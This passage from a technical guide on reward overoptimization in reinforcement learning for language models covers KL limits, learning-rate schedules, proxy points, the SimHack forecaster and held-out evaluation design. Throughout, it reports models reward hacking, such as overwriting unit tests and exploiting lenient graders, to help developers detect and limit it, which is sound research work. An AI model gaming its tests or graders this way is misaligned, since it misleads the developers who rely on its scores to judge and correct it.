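The formula is least reliable at the very start of training. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge can't be right. They kept the formula because the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed another constant. It probably overstates the gain from very short runs, so the 60% in the first row of the table may be too high.

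The curve is also an average over many prompts. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado (−0.34), and out of 30,000 it was a pothole (0.55). A developer who judges the trend from a handful of prompts could easily see a peak where there is none.

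Gao and colleagues tested the formula mainly on general instructions of the kind used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. They warned that it may fail if models become able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, or if behavior changes abruptly. For example, a smooth curve fitted to the early steps of Wu and Tang's runs would not have predicted the takeover. The set-up also treats the gold model's scores as correct, so it cannot show any gap between the labels and what people want.

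Not every imperfect proxy causes a decline in true quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. This is an exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that aggressive optimization "inevitably" harms true quality at high KL distances. True quality declines only if the proxy's errors get worse in the kinds of output that optimization favors. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), studied choosing among sampled answers and found conditions for four different curves: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

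Some of the reward may come from hacking even while the curve is rising. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak and a strong grader of medical and science answers with a panel of even stronger graders. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 76–82% of judgments, and the strong one on 92%. The models improved during training, but they also earned more credit that the panel would not have given. The strong grader reduced this extra credit but did not eliminate it. The peak is the point where the losses from hacking begin to outweigh the real improvement, so a model stopped there may already hack a good deal.

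### Steps, KL distance or proxy score

A step count is the easiest limit to set, but it transfers poorly to other set-ups, because changing the batch size, the learning rate or the number of updates per batch changes how far the model moves in one step. KL distance measures that movement directly, so it is a better unit for comparing runs that use the same method. For example, two GPT-3 models peaked at nearly the same KL distance.

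KL distance is not a reliable way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples gives a KL distance of only about 10 nats, while PPO needs a much larger distance for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can also change in ways that add KL distance without affecting the proxy reward or the gold reward.

A KL distance that is safe for one model may be harmful for another, even with the same method and model family. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing immediately, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at similar KL distances.

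In a more extreme case, *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on legal questions. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the logged KL distance stayed below 0.01. That sample is small, but a test of the fully trained model on 320 questions confirmed the decline. It got 141 questions wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of the original model's mistakes. No ordinary KL limit would have stopped this run in time. However, the logged values may be averages per token, as is common in GRPO software. At 0.007 nats per token, a 300-token answer would have a KL distance of about 2 nats. Developers should check whether their software reports KL per token or per answer before they copy a limit from elsewhere.

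The proxy score is a third possible unit. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL distance. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used the proxy score to control training. They defined a **proxy point** as the value of a proxy reward beyond which increases lower the gold evaluation.

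The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One was METEOR, which measures how closely the words match a reference reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. The gold evaluation averaged other automatic measures of wording and diversity, so it was a rather weak stand-in for human judgment. They first trained models on each reward alone, with five random seeds and no KL penalty. In both cases the gold evaluation rose and then fell, which gave a proxy point for each reward.

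When the two rewards were combined, a surface fitted to the gold evaluation peaked at different reward values from the proxy points found for each reward alone. A single step limit also suits a combined reward poorly, because one part may already be overoptimized while another is still useful. Moskovitz and colleagues instead let the training algorithm adjust the rewards' weights to keep each reward near its own proxy point. Their best version outperformed ordinary PPO and held up better when they trained three times longer than the settings were tuned for. Setting the target rewards 10% too low made the gold evaluation level off sooner, and setting them 10% too high made the evaluation score worse.

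Finding the proxy points took ten runs, although a search procedure that adjusted the targets during training needed only one. Both approaches still required some gold evaluations. A stopping rule by Karwowski and colleagues (2024) relies instead on an assumption about how wrong the proxy can be. Proxy points can also differ between runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single learned reward model, repeated the search several times and used the most conservative point it found.

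A cap on the proxy score can work well against a sudden exploit if the developer knows roughly what score a model can reach without cheating. With the loophole closed, Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini reached a success rate that would have earned it an average reward of at most about 0.96 points. The model that overwrote the tests averaged nearly 3.5. A cap of 1.5 points would have ended that run early in the exploit's spread, but it would also have stopped a model that had really learned to solve more than a third of the problems.

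### Is a KL penalty the same as early stopping?

A KL penalty slows a run's movement away from the starting model, and the run may settle at some distance even without a step limit. Gao and colleagues compared penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty made the score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given distance. They described this effect as "akin to early stopping" and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

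In a forum discussion under a post by the paper's first author (username leogao), a reader asked whether the team had quantified the equivalence, and whether a stopped model and a penalized model at the same distance had learned similar things. The reply was that the gold curves simply overlapped in the plot, and that the team had no data on how similar the models were. The team had seen the same pattern in other environments but also had some evidence of settings where it did not appear. They were less confident in it than in the paper's other results.

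Another reader noticed that, at the same KL distance, penalized models had higher proxy scores than models stopped early, so the two methods must have produced different models that the gold model rated equally. The authors guessed that the extra steps a penalized run needs to reach a given distance might "do something weird". If those steps go into exploiting the proxy, the penalty has a drawback that doesn't appear in the gold score.

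For a single exploit, the two controls clearly differ in theory. Suppose training maximizes the raw reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL distance. The best model under this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. An exploit that starts at rate $p_0$ and earns $\Delta$ more than the alternative therefore ends at a rate $p$ given by

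$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\Delta/\lambda}.$$

With a starting rate of 1% and a lead of 3 points, the exploit settles at 17% when $\lambda$ is 1, at 80% when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and at almost 100% when $\lambda$ is 0.1. A strong penalty can therefore limit an exploit however long the run lasts, while early stopping only leaves it at the rate it has reached. But the penalty also limits an equally rare honest solution with the same reward to the same rate. These numbers would differ under GRPO, which rescales the rewards.

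Experiments that move the reference point are further evidence that a penalty does more than set how far training moves the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaced the reference model in the penalty with the current model. This worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start, and better than weakening the penalty on a schedule that should, in theory, have led to the same final model. The paper's explanation is that the resets, unlike the schedule, kept each stage of training close to a region where the reward model was reliable.

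Resetting the reference model also affects how a KL limit works. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used resets to keep long reasoning runs going, because the KL penalty gradually came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. Each reset returns the KL distance in the penalty to zero, so a developer who wants to limit the total movement has to measure the distance from the original model separately.

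### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. These methods have no separate proxy score to exploit, so one might expect less overoptimization.

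*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset. When the penalty was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse. The peak may have come even earlier, since the researchers evaluated only four intermediate checkpoints. A single pass, which is often a cautious choice in supervised learning, could therefore be several times too long here.

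The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none under IPO. The training loss didn't help in deciding when to stop, because it had little relation to the quality of the summaries. The model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones didn't help either.

Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula also fitted these results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as their formula, but it predicts a greater loss from stopping late. If the gain follows $d(a - bd)$, stopping at $k$ times the peak distance keeps $k(2-k)$ of the peak gain. Stopping at half the peak distance then keeps 75% of the gain, and stopping at twice the peak distance keeps none of it, compared with 61% under the logarithmic formula. Since the data can't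 determine which curve is right, the loss from overshooting is quite uncertain even when the position of the peak is known.

### A larger replication

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a simple formula. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$ nats, the gain grew roughly in proportion to

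$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

The first term comes from the data. A dataset of comparisons can only help identify the best response it covers, and the expected maximum of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number. The second term grows with the square root of the KL distance. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, further optimization gets no more benefit from the data and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

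The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 2.3 nats. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the limit from 10.3 to 12.6 nats and the achievable gain by about 11%. In practice the limits would be lower, because a comparison made for one prompt provides little information about many others.

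The formula explained 97–99% of the variation across model sizes and levels of label noise. But Aouad and colleagues tested it by choosing among sampled answers and by reweighting their probabilities, not by running PPO. Because PPO uses far more KL distance for the same improvement, these limits would probably be much too strict for it. The rule is more useful as a warning that collecting more data raises the limits only slightly.

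### Longer runs on verifiable rewards

Since about 2025, many developers have trained models for hundreds or thousands of steps on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by, for example, checking for an exact answer or running unit tests. Some researchers have argued for dropping the KL penalty in this setting because they think a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason. The curves vary across published runs, and several lack the peak where a step limit is supposed to stop training.

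*ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts, using a reward based on the structure of the chart. The paper extended the run to 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, and had GPT-4o judge the results separately. The reward and the judge's scores moved together, except that the visual quality score dipped slightly, from 3.6 to 3.5, after step 1,500. The paper concluded that the main reason to stop between 1,000 and 1,500 steps was to save computation.

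Hacking can also level off. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained coding models on an easier dataset and saw less hacking than on harder problems. To check whether the exploit needed more time, the researchers doubled the runs from 400 to 800 steps. Neither the hacking rate nor performance changed significantly. This agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that easier problems can keep a model on honest solutions. It also means that once hacking has levelled off, a somewhat shorter run won't reduce it, so a step limit only has an effect if it ends training before the exploit spreads.

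A third set of runs did peak, but apparently for a different reason. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained models on simulated Linux security tasks for 1,000 steps with four versions of the reward. In all four, success on held-out tasks peaked at 87–90% and then fell, while success on the training tasks stayed high. The paper attributes the fall mainly to overfitting to the training scenarios, which more varied scenarios could reduce. A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds also lowered final held-out success by 8 points, probably because the models learned to try familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. Part of the apparent decline may be chance, since each checkpoint had only 100 held-out runs and the best of ten noisy scores tends to be too high.

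A fixed step limit would have treated all these runs alike, cutting some short for no benefit. It is most useful when an earlier run with a similar reward has shown when problems begin. If a run faces both gradual decline and a known exploit, the limit has to be the earlier of the two estimated steps, which can mean losing much of the possible gain. Suppose the gold score should peak around step 590, but the exploit could appear in half of all responses as early as step 17. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, stopping at step 17 would keep at most about 13% of the possible gain, and probably less because the formula overestimates the gain near the start. In that case, fixing the loophole first would help far more than any choice of step limit.

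## Choosing the learning rate and its schedule

A lower learning rate might produce a model with fewer exploits at any given level of intended skill. Or it might produce the same sequence of models more slowly, in which case a developer could get the same result by stopping a faster run earlier. In the simple growth model, a lower rate only slows training. Real runs depart from that model in several ways, and the little experimental evidence available suggests that the rate sometimes affects more than the speed of training.

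### Why the rate cancels out

In the growth equation, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps to onset, and the same scaling applies to learning the task. Let $p$ be the exploit rate and $c$ the share of responses that solve the task honestly. Each update changes both, and the learning rate multiplies the whole update:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,F(p,c), \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = \eta\,G(p,c).$$

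Here $F$ and $G$ stand for everything else that affects the update, such as the rewards and the current probabilities. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{dp}{dc} = \frac{F(p,c)}{G(p,c)},$$

which does not contain $\eta$. A model that solves 40% of problems honestly therefore has the same exploit rate whatever learning rate it trained with. If a run reaches 40% at step 40 and onset at step 60, a run at half the rate gets there at steps 80 and 120. Only the summed learning rate matters. The slower run does leave more steps between the two events, so a developer who saves a checkpoint every ten steps has more models to choose from.

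Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the more general case of gradient flow, an idealized form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They derive a condition for when wrong answers make up a growing share of the answers that a grader accepts. One part is a feedback loop in which accepted wrong answers contribute more to the update as they become more common. The other depends on whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favors the accepted wrong ones. A lower learning rate shrinks both parts by the same factor, so it can slow the growth but not reverse it.

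### Schedules and the summed learning rate

Many runs start with a short warm-up and then lower the learning rate as training goes on. A common choice is cosine decay, which takes the rate from its peak to zero over $T$ steps:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

The total is about $\eta_{\max}T/2$, half that of a constant rate. The table compares three schedules for a 200-step run, ignoring warm-up.

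| Schedule | Summed rate, in multiples of the peak rate | Share used by step 50 | By step 100 | By step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 200 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Linear decay to zero | 100 | 44% | 75% | 94% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 100 | 48% | 82% | 98% |

The learning rate summed over all steps limits how far an exploit can grow. Suppose an exploit starts at 1% and would reach 50% after 150 steps at a constant rate. A 200-step cosine run with the same peak rate does only as much updating as 100 steps at the constant rate, so the GRPO growth equation puts the exploit at about 7% when the run ends. Honest learning is limited in the same way.

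Stopping a run early when its learning rate decays reduces total updating by less than the step count suggests. A 200-step cosine run has done 82% of its updating by step 100, whereas a run planned for 100 steps would do only 50% as much as the full 200-step run. Extending the planned length raises the cap on total updating, because the software stretches the whole schedule.

If a run has no fixed end, the sum of the learning rates over all steps can grow without limit even when the rate falls towards zero. With $\eta_t = \eta_0/t$, for example, the sum is $5.9\,\eta_0$ after 200 steps and $8.2\,\eta_0$ after 2,000, and it never stops growing. If the rate instead shrinks by 1% at every step, the sum never exceeds $100\,\eta_0$.

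### Where real runs depart from the model

**Noise** is one reason two runs with the same summed learning rate can differ. Each update is noisy because it comes from a limited sample of responses. Over $N$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the consistent part of the updates adds up in proportion to $\eta N$, while independent noise adds up in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{N}$. A run with a tenth of the rate and ten times as many steps accumulates about a third as much noise.

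However, that slower run also generates ten times as many responses, so it has more chances to find a rare exploit. Suppose the exploit appears once in 100,000 responses and the model writes 256 per step. A 200-step run has a 40% chance of producing it at least once, and a 2,000-step run has a 99% chance. But the slower run reinforces each discovery only a tenth as strongly, so it is hard to say in general which run is safer.

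Clipping in PPO has no effect on the first update made with a batch, because the model is still identical to the one that generated the responses. With several updates per batch, a higher learning rate makes the model reach the clipping limit sooner, which offsets some of the increase. In that case, halving the rate slows training by less than a factor of two.

**Stale samples** occur when a set-up generates the next batch while the optimizer is still processing the last one. For example, the runs in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained on responses that were one update out of date. A higher learning rate makes the current model differ more from the one that generated the responses, so the optimizer may keep pushing towards a behavior that the current model has already adopted.

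Adam rescales updates using running averages of recent gradients, so multiplying every gradient by ten leaves the update almost unchanged. A small but consistent gradient, such as one from a rare exploit, can therefore move the weights much further than it would under plain gradient descent. The averages also cover a fixed number of steps, and the weights change less over those steps when the learning rate is lower, so even without noise, two runs at different rates would not follow exactly the same path.

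A lower rate can also look better because the model learns the task before the exploit. Once honest performance has levelled off, further updates mostly strengthen the exploit. In a run of fixed length, a lower rate then gives a better final model, but an earlier checkpoint from the faster run might be just as good. The exploit can appear soon after the model has learned the task. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating rose sharply as true reward levelled off in two of their models, and as true reward fell in two others.

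### A controlled sweep on a tiny model

Few published experiments vary the learning rate and measure hacking. In the most direct one, *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. There were 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. The grader accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer for each problem. In one version the planted answer was the same for every problem, and in another each problem had its own.

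Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. The table shows how that share changed after 400 steps with Adam, averaged over ten seeds.

| Learning rate | Final proxy reward (same wrong answer everywhere) | Change in wrong share, same wrong answer everywhere | Change in wrong share, different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.997 | −5 points | −10 points |
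| 0.001 | 1.000 | +3 points | −10 points |
| 0.003 | 1.000 | +60 points | −10 points |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | +87 points | +21 points |

Runs with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 both reached essentially full reward, but about 73% of accepted answers were wrong at the higher rate, compared with 16% at the lower one. If the learning rate had affected only speed, models with the same proxy reward should have had similar exploit rates. However, all the runs had the same length, so the learning rate summed over steps was three times as large in the faster run, and some of the extra hacking may have come after the reward reached its maximum. A 1,200-step run at the lower rate would help separate the effect of the learning rate itself from the effect of this larger total.

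The result also depended on the training method, so a low rate that is safe under one method may not be safe under another. The Adam runs in the table used exact gradients, and a rate of 0.001 raised the wrong share by 3 points. When Li and colleagues used GRPO with eight sampled answers per problem, the same rate raised it by 62 points. The number of steps and the summed rate were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. With plain gradient descent, the model ended up giving the shared wrong answer almost every time, even at the lowest rate tested.

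Training reinforces a wrong answer that is accepted on every problem each time the model gives it, while one accepted on only a single problem becomes less likely whenever another problem's grader rejects it. In a separate test, fixing the grader to reject a shared wrong answer helped more at the higher learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, it left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing an equal number of separate wrong answers, and at 0.003 the difference was 38 points.

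Li and colleagues chose a learning rate without a gold evaluation by taking the lowest rate whose final proxy reward was within 0.001 of the best. In the version with a shared wrong answer, this rule gave a learning rate of 0.001 and avoided the rates with severe hacking. The result is only weak evidence about large language models, because the model was so small and earlier training had planted the exploits, but the rule takes little effort to try.

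### Forecasting onset with SimHack

Deng and colleagues studied much larger models, and their simulator, SimHack, forecasts onset without running the training in question. It does not model the weights. For each coding problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model will solve the problem, hack it or do neither. A forecast works as follows:

1. Sample the starting model to estimate the three probabilities for every problem. For the loophole that let models overwrite tests, the researchers drew 1,024 responses per problem.
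2. Select problems in the order that the planned run would use, and draw simulated responses from their current probabilities.
3. Score each response relative to the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities, including those of problems outside the batch, because learning to hack one problem can make hacking others more likely.
5. Repeat until the end of the run, then simulate the whole run again with new random draws to get a range of onsets.

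The researchers fitted the strength of the effects in the fourth stage to ten earlier runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, then forecast eight training recipes for the 4-billion-parameter version. They compared each forecast with ten real runs. The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs. It also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three real runs of the larger model.

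One of the eight recipes makes these averages look slightly better than they should. It used a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007, and both methods had an error of exactly zero on it. The researchers recorded the last step as the onset whenever a run never reached 50%, so hacking probably did not take over in any of its runs. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

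The lower learning rate apparently prevented hacking from taking over, but this doesn't show that it produced better models. The runs used cosine decay and averaged about 190 steps. Assuming a 200-step run that decays to zero, the standard recipe's summed learning rate passes the slower recipe's full-run total by about step 50. So if hacking normally starts later than that, the slower runs would have ended before it could take over, even if the lower rate only slowed training.

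SimHack treats a change in learning rate as a change in the size of each update. Deng and colleagues report that its forecasts carried over reasonably well to unseen learning rates, which mildly supports the view that speed explains much of the effect in their environment.

With the same starting model, hacking could also start earlier with 32 or 64 responses per problem than with 16. Ordering the problems from easy to hard led to earlier hacking than many other orders, possibly because the hard problems at the end offered few honest successes to compete with the exploit. The researchers also used the simulator to select four promising problem orders. In real training with these orders, hacking started 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the longer training before onset.

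The schedule also interacts with the order of the problems. Under cosine decay, the last quarter of the problems receives about 2.5% of the summed learning rate, so moving hack-prone problems to the end also lowers the rate at which the model learns from them.

These onsets can't be compared directly with those in some other studies, because the hacking rate for the test-overwriting loophole includes failed attempts and correct solutions that came with tampered tests. The rate can therefore pass 50% before half of the responses earn reward through the exploit.

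### Accuracy sweeps and low-rank fine-tuning

Most other learning-rate comparisons measure accuracy or reward but not the exploit rate. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that math accuracy ended 3.4 points lower at a rate of 0.000002 than at 0.000001, and 11.1 points lower at 0.000003. The uncertainty range for the 11.1-point drop just included zero. Accuracy alone can't show whether hacking or unstable training was the cause. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) varied the rate, KL penalty and batch size for PPO and GRPO, but compared reward gained against KL distance. Gao and colleagues mostly kept PPO's default settings and noted that other settings might show different trends.

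Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added matrices. Their **rank** limits how complex the change to each weight matrix can be. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the best learning rate under one common set-up was inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, including in reinforcement learning, so going from rank 8 to rank 32 would halve it. The study chose the best rate by test reward, which would not reveal hacking if the test used the same flawed scoring as training.

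Using the same training protocol at every rank can ruin a run. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on hard math problems. Accuracy was 79% at rank 1 and 73% at rank 64, then collapsed to 5% at rank 128. The results come from a single seed, and which ranks avoided collapse also depended on batch size. A developer who compared exploit rates across these runs could mistake the collapsed model for a safe one.

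A low rank might also keep the model closer to its starting point. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on KL distance that depends on the rank, for a simplified one-layer model. Like any KL limit, it would have to be very tight to stop a single exploit from spreading.

### Changing direction instead of speed

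A method that changes the direction of updates could alter the balance between task learning and hacking, which a lower learning rate can't do in the growth model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference in direction between clean and hacking runs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with a loophole in the prompt, at a constant learning rate of 0.00001.

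They measured the total change in each weight matrix by steps 20 and 80, and used singular value decomposition to find the leading direction of each change. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In the clean run it averaged around 0.8 across layers. In the hacking run it was about 0.2 lower for nearly every type of weight matrix, and the least aligned layers sometimes fell below 0.1.

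Drift may therefore be a symptom of hacking, but this result doesn't show that it gives early warning. The proxy reward in ordinary training levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the comparison includes the period when hacking took over. Some rotation is also normal. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that update directions rotated faster in reinforcement learning than in supervised training at small learning rates, and that the gap narrowed at higher rates. A drift threshold taken from one run may therefore not suit a run with a different learning rate.

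Deng, Huang and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, kept the $K$ leading directions of the resulting change as the columns of a matrix $U$, and replaced each reinforcement learning gradient $G$ with

$$G' = U\Lambda U^{\top}G,$$

where $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the stronger directions. This removes any part of the update that lies outside the trusted directions.

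The projection delayed hacking. With one trusted direction, the proxy reward did not reach its hacking level within 400 steps, and with five or ten, the model did not hack until step 200. In ordinary training, true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. Runs with the projection still had a true reward between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. If the batch size counts responses, as in common GRPO software, two passes take about 190 steps, so the scores for five and ten directions would come from just before hacking began.

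Part of this delay could come from smaller updates, because the projection discards some of the gradient and scales down much of the rest. The highest true reward under projection was 0.541, somewhat above the peak in ordinary training, and slower training alone would not explain that difference. But the test set had at most about 1,500 problems, so some of the difference could be chance. A comparison with an ordinary run at a lower learning rate, made at the same true reward, would better test whether smaller updates explain the delay. The paper describes itself as preliminary. The method also needs clean examples that represent the intended task well.

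### Comparing rates at equal task performance

Comparing learning rates at the same step makes the lower one look better at preventing reward hacking, because that model has learned less of everything. The following example assumes that the learning rate affects only how fast the model learns. The exploit rates start at 1% and are calculated from the GRPO growth equation, and the gold pass rates are invented.

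| Learning rate | Step | Summed rate | Gold pass rate | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 50 | 0.001 | 32% | 4% |
| 0.00002 | 100 | 0.002 | 36% | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 0.001 | 32% | 4% |
| 0.00001 | 200 | 0.002 | 36% | 50% |

Lowering the learning rate gained nothing here, because both runs have the same exploit rate at a gold pass rate of 32%. At step 100, the lower rate seems to have cut hacking from 50% to 4% while losing only 4 points on the gold evaluation, but the faster run had already produced an equally good model at step 50, with half the computation.

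A fair sweep could work like this:

1. Choose three or four learning rates, each about three times the next, and keep the starting model, problems, number of responses per problem and shape of the schedule the same. Use the same set of problem orders for every rate.
2. Make each run long enough to reach a similar summed rate. If the highest rate runs for 200 steps, rates three and nine times lower need about 600 and 1,800. The lowest rate will take up most of the budget.
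3. Run at least five seeds per rate. In Li and colleagues' ten runs at a rate of 0.001 with a shared wrong answer, the final share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56%. Even five runs can misplace the median onset, as in the SimHack comparison, so small differences between rates may mean little.
4. Save checkpoints at equal intervals of summed rate, and measure the gold score and exploit rate of each one.
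5. Pick a gold score that most runs reach, and record the exploit rate when each run first gets there. A score can occur twice if the gold evaluation rises and then falls, and the later model may hack far more. Runs that never reach the target should be reported too, since leaving them out would flatter rates that often fail.
6. Compare the medians and ranges across seeds, and repeat the comparison at a higher and a lower gold score.

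If both learning rates give similar exploit rates at each gold score, the higher rate with an earlier stop is just as good and takes fewer steps. If the lower rate consistently gives less hacking at the same gold score, the extra steps may be worthwhile.

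## Building the held-out evaluation and choosing a checkpoint

A gold score and an exploit rate are estimates from a limited sample of responses. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest of twenty noisy scores may choose one that scored well by chance. It is therefore best to decide before the run starts what to measure, how many samples to draw and when to stop.

### Choosing the gold measure

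For chat models, the most direct measure is human comparison. People choose the better of two answers, one from the checkpoint and one a reference. The checkpoint's **win rate** is the share of comparisons it wins. Human comparison is slow and expensive, so few developers can afford it at every checkpoint.

Hidden tests work well as a held-out evaluation for code. Khalifa and colleagues used them when they moved from number puzzles to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They left up to three tests per problem visible and hid the rest. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has not necessarily cheated, because a genuine attempt can also miss an unusual case. The researchers therefore gave a monitor the solution and both sets of tests, and had it judge whether the solution was an exploit. This distinction affects the count of exploits but not the gold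 score, since the program is wrong either way.

For open-ended answers, a second reward model is the option that requires the fewest resources. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on each half, optimized against one and scored the results with both. The second model can reveal errors specific to the first, but not biases found in both halves of the data.

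These options combine well. A cheap measure can follow the whole run, and human raters can then compare the two or three best checkpoints.

The details of the measure, whichever one is used, have to stay fixed for the whole run. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small reinforcement learning runs, describes two evaluations of the same search agent that averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, each with 500 questions per dataset. Verma had not found the cause but listed possible ones, such as the question files, the description of the search tool, the code that extracts answers and the state of the search index. The gap of nearly 8 points is larger than most differences between neighboring checkpoints.

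### Counting known exploits

An average score can hide an exploit that is still rare, so the evaluation should also count exploits directly. A program can easily find some exploits, such as code that writes to a test file, but others need a judge that reads the solution.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a judge. It examined the verifier and the submissions that had passed the tests, and submissions it classified as successful hacks received no reward. The team also looked for inconsistent grades on nearly identical patches and for suspicious passing solutions, which can reveal exploits that nobody has listed. But a judge that affects the reward is no longer a held-out measure, because training may favor hacks that it misses. A developer who trains with such a judge needs a different detector, or human readers, for the evaluation.

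Saving full responses also helps. Verma logged every search query, the number of tool calls, whether the retrieved text supported the answer, and how each incorrect answer went wrong. In one of his runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and he thinks this log would have revealed the problem.

The exploit rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Khalifa and colleagues divided confirmed cheats by solutions that passed the visible tests. If a tenth of all responses pass and half of those cheat, that rate is 50%, whereas the rate among all responses is 5%. The rate among passing solutions describes how the model earns its reward, but the rate among all responses belongs in the growth equation.

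The exploit rate works better as a limit than as part of a combined score. In a weighted average, a few points of extra accuracy could offset a good deal of cheating. A rule such as "the best gold score among checkpoints with an exploit rate below 1%" prevents this.

### How many samples to draw

Suppose two checkpoints have true win rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$. A usual standard is to accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal models and to ask for 80% **power**, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Each checkpoint then needs about

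$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

comparisons, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that match the two requirements. Telling 60% from 55% takes about 1,530 comparisons per checkpoint, or more than 30,000 for a run with twenty checkpoints. Telling 60% from 50% takes only about 385, and telling 60% from 58% takes about 9,500. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation.

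Using the same prompts for both checkpoints usually reduces the number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates the variance of the difference between two models into three parts:

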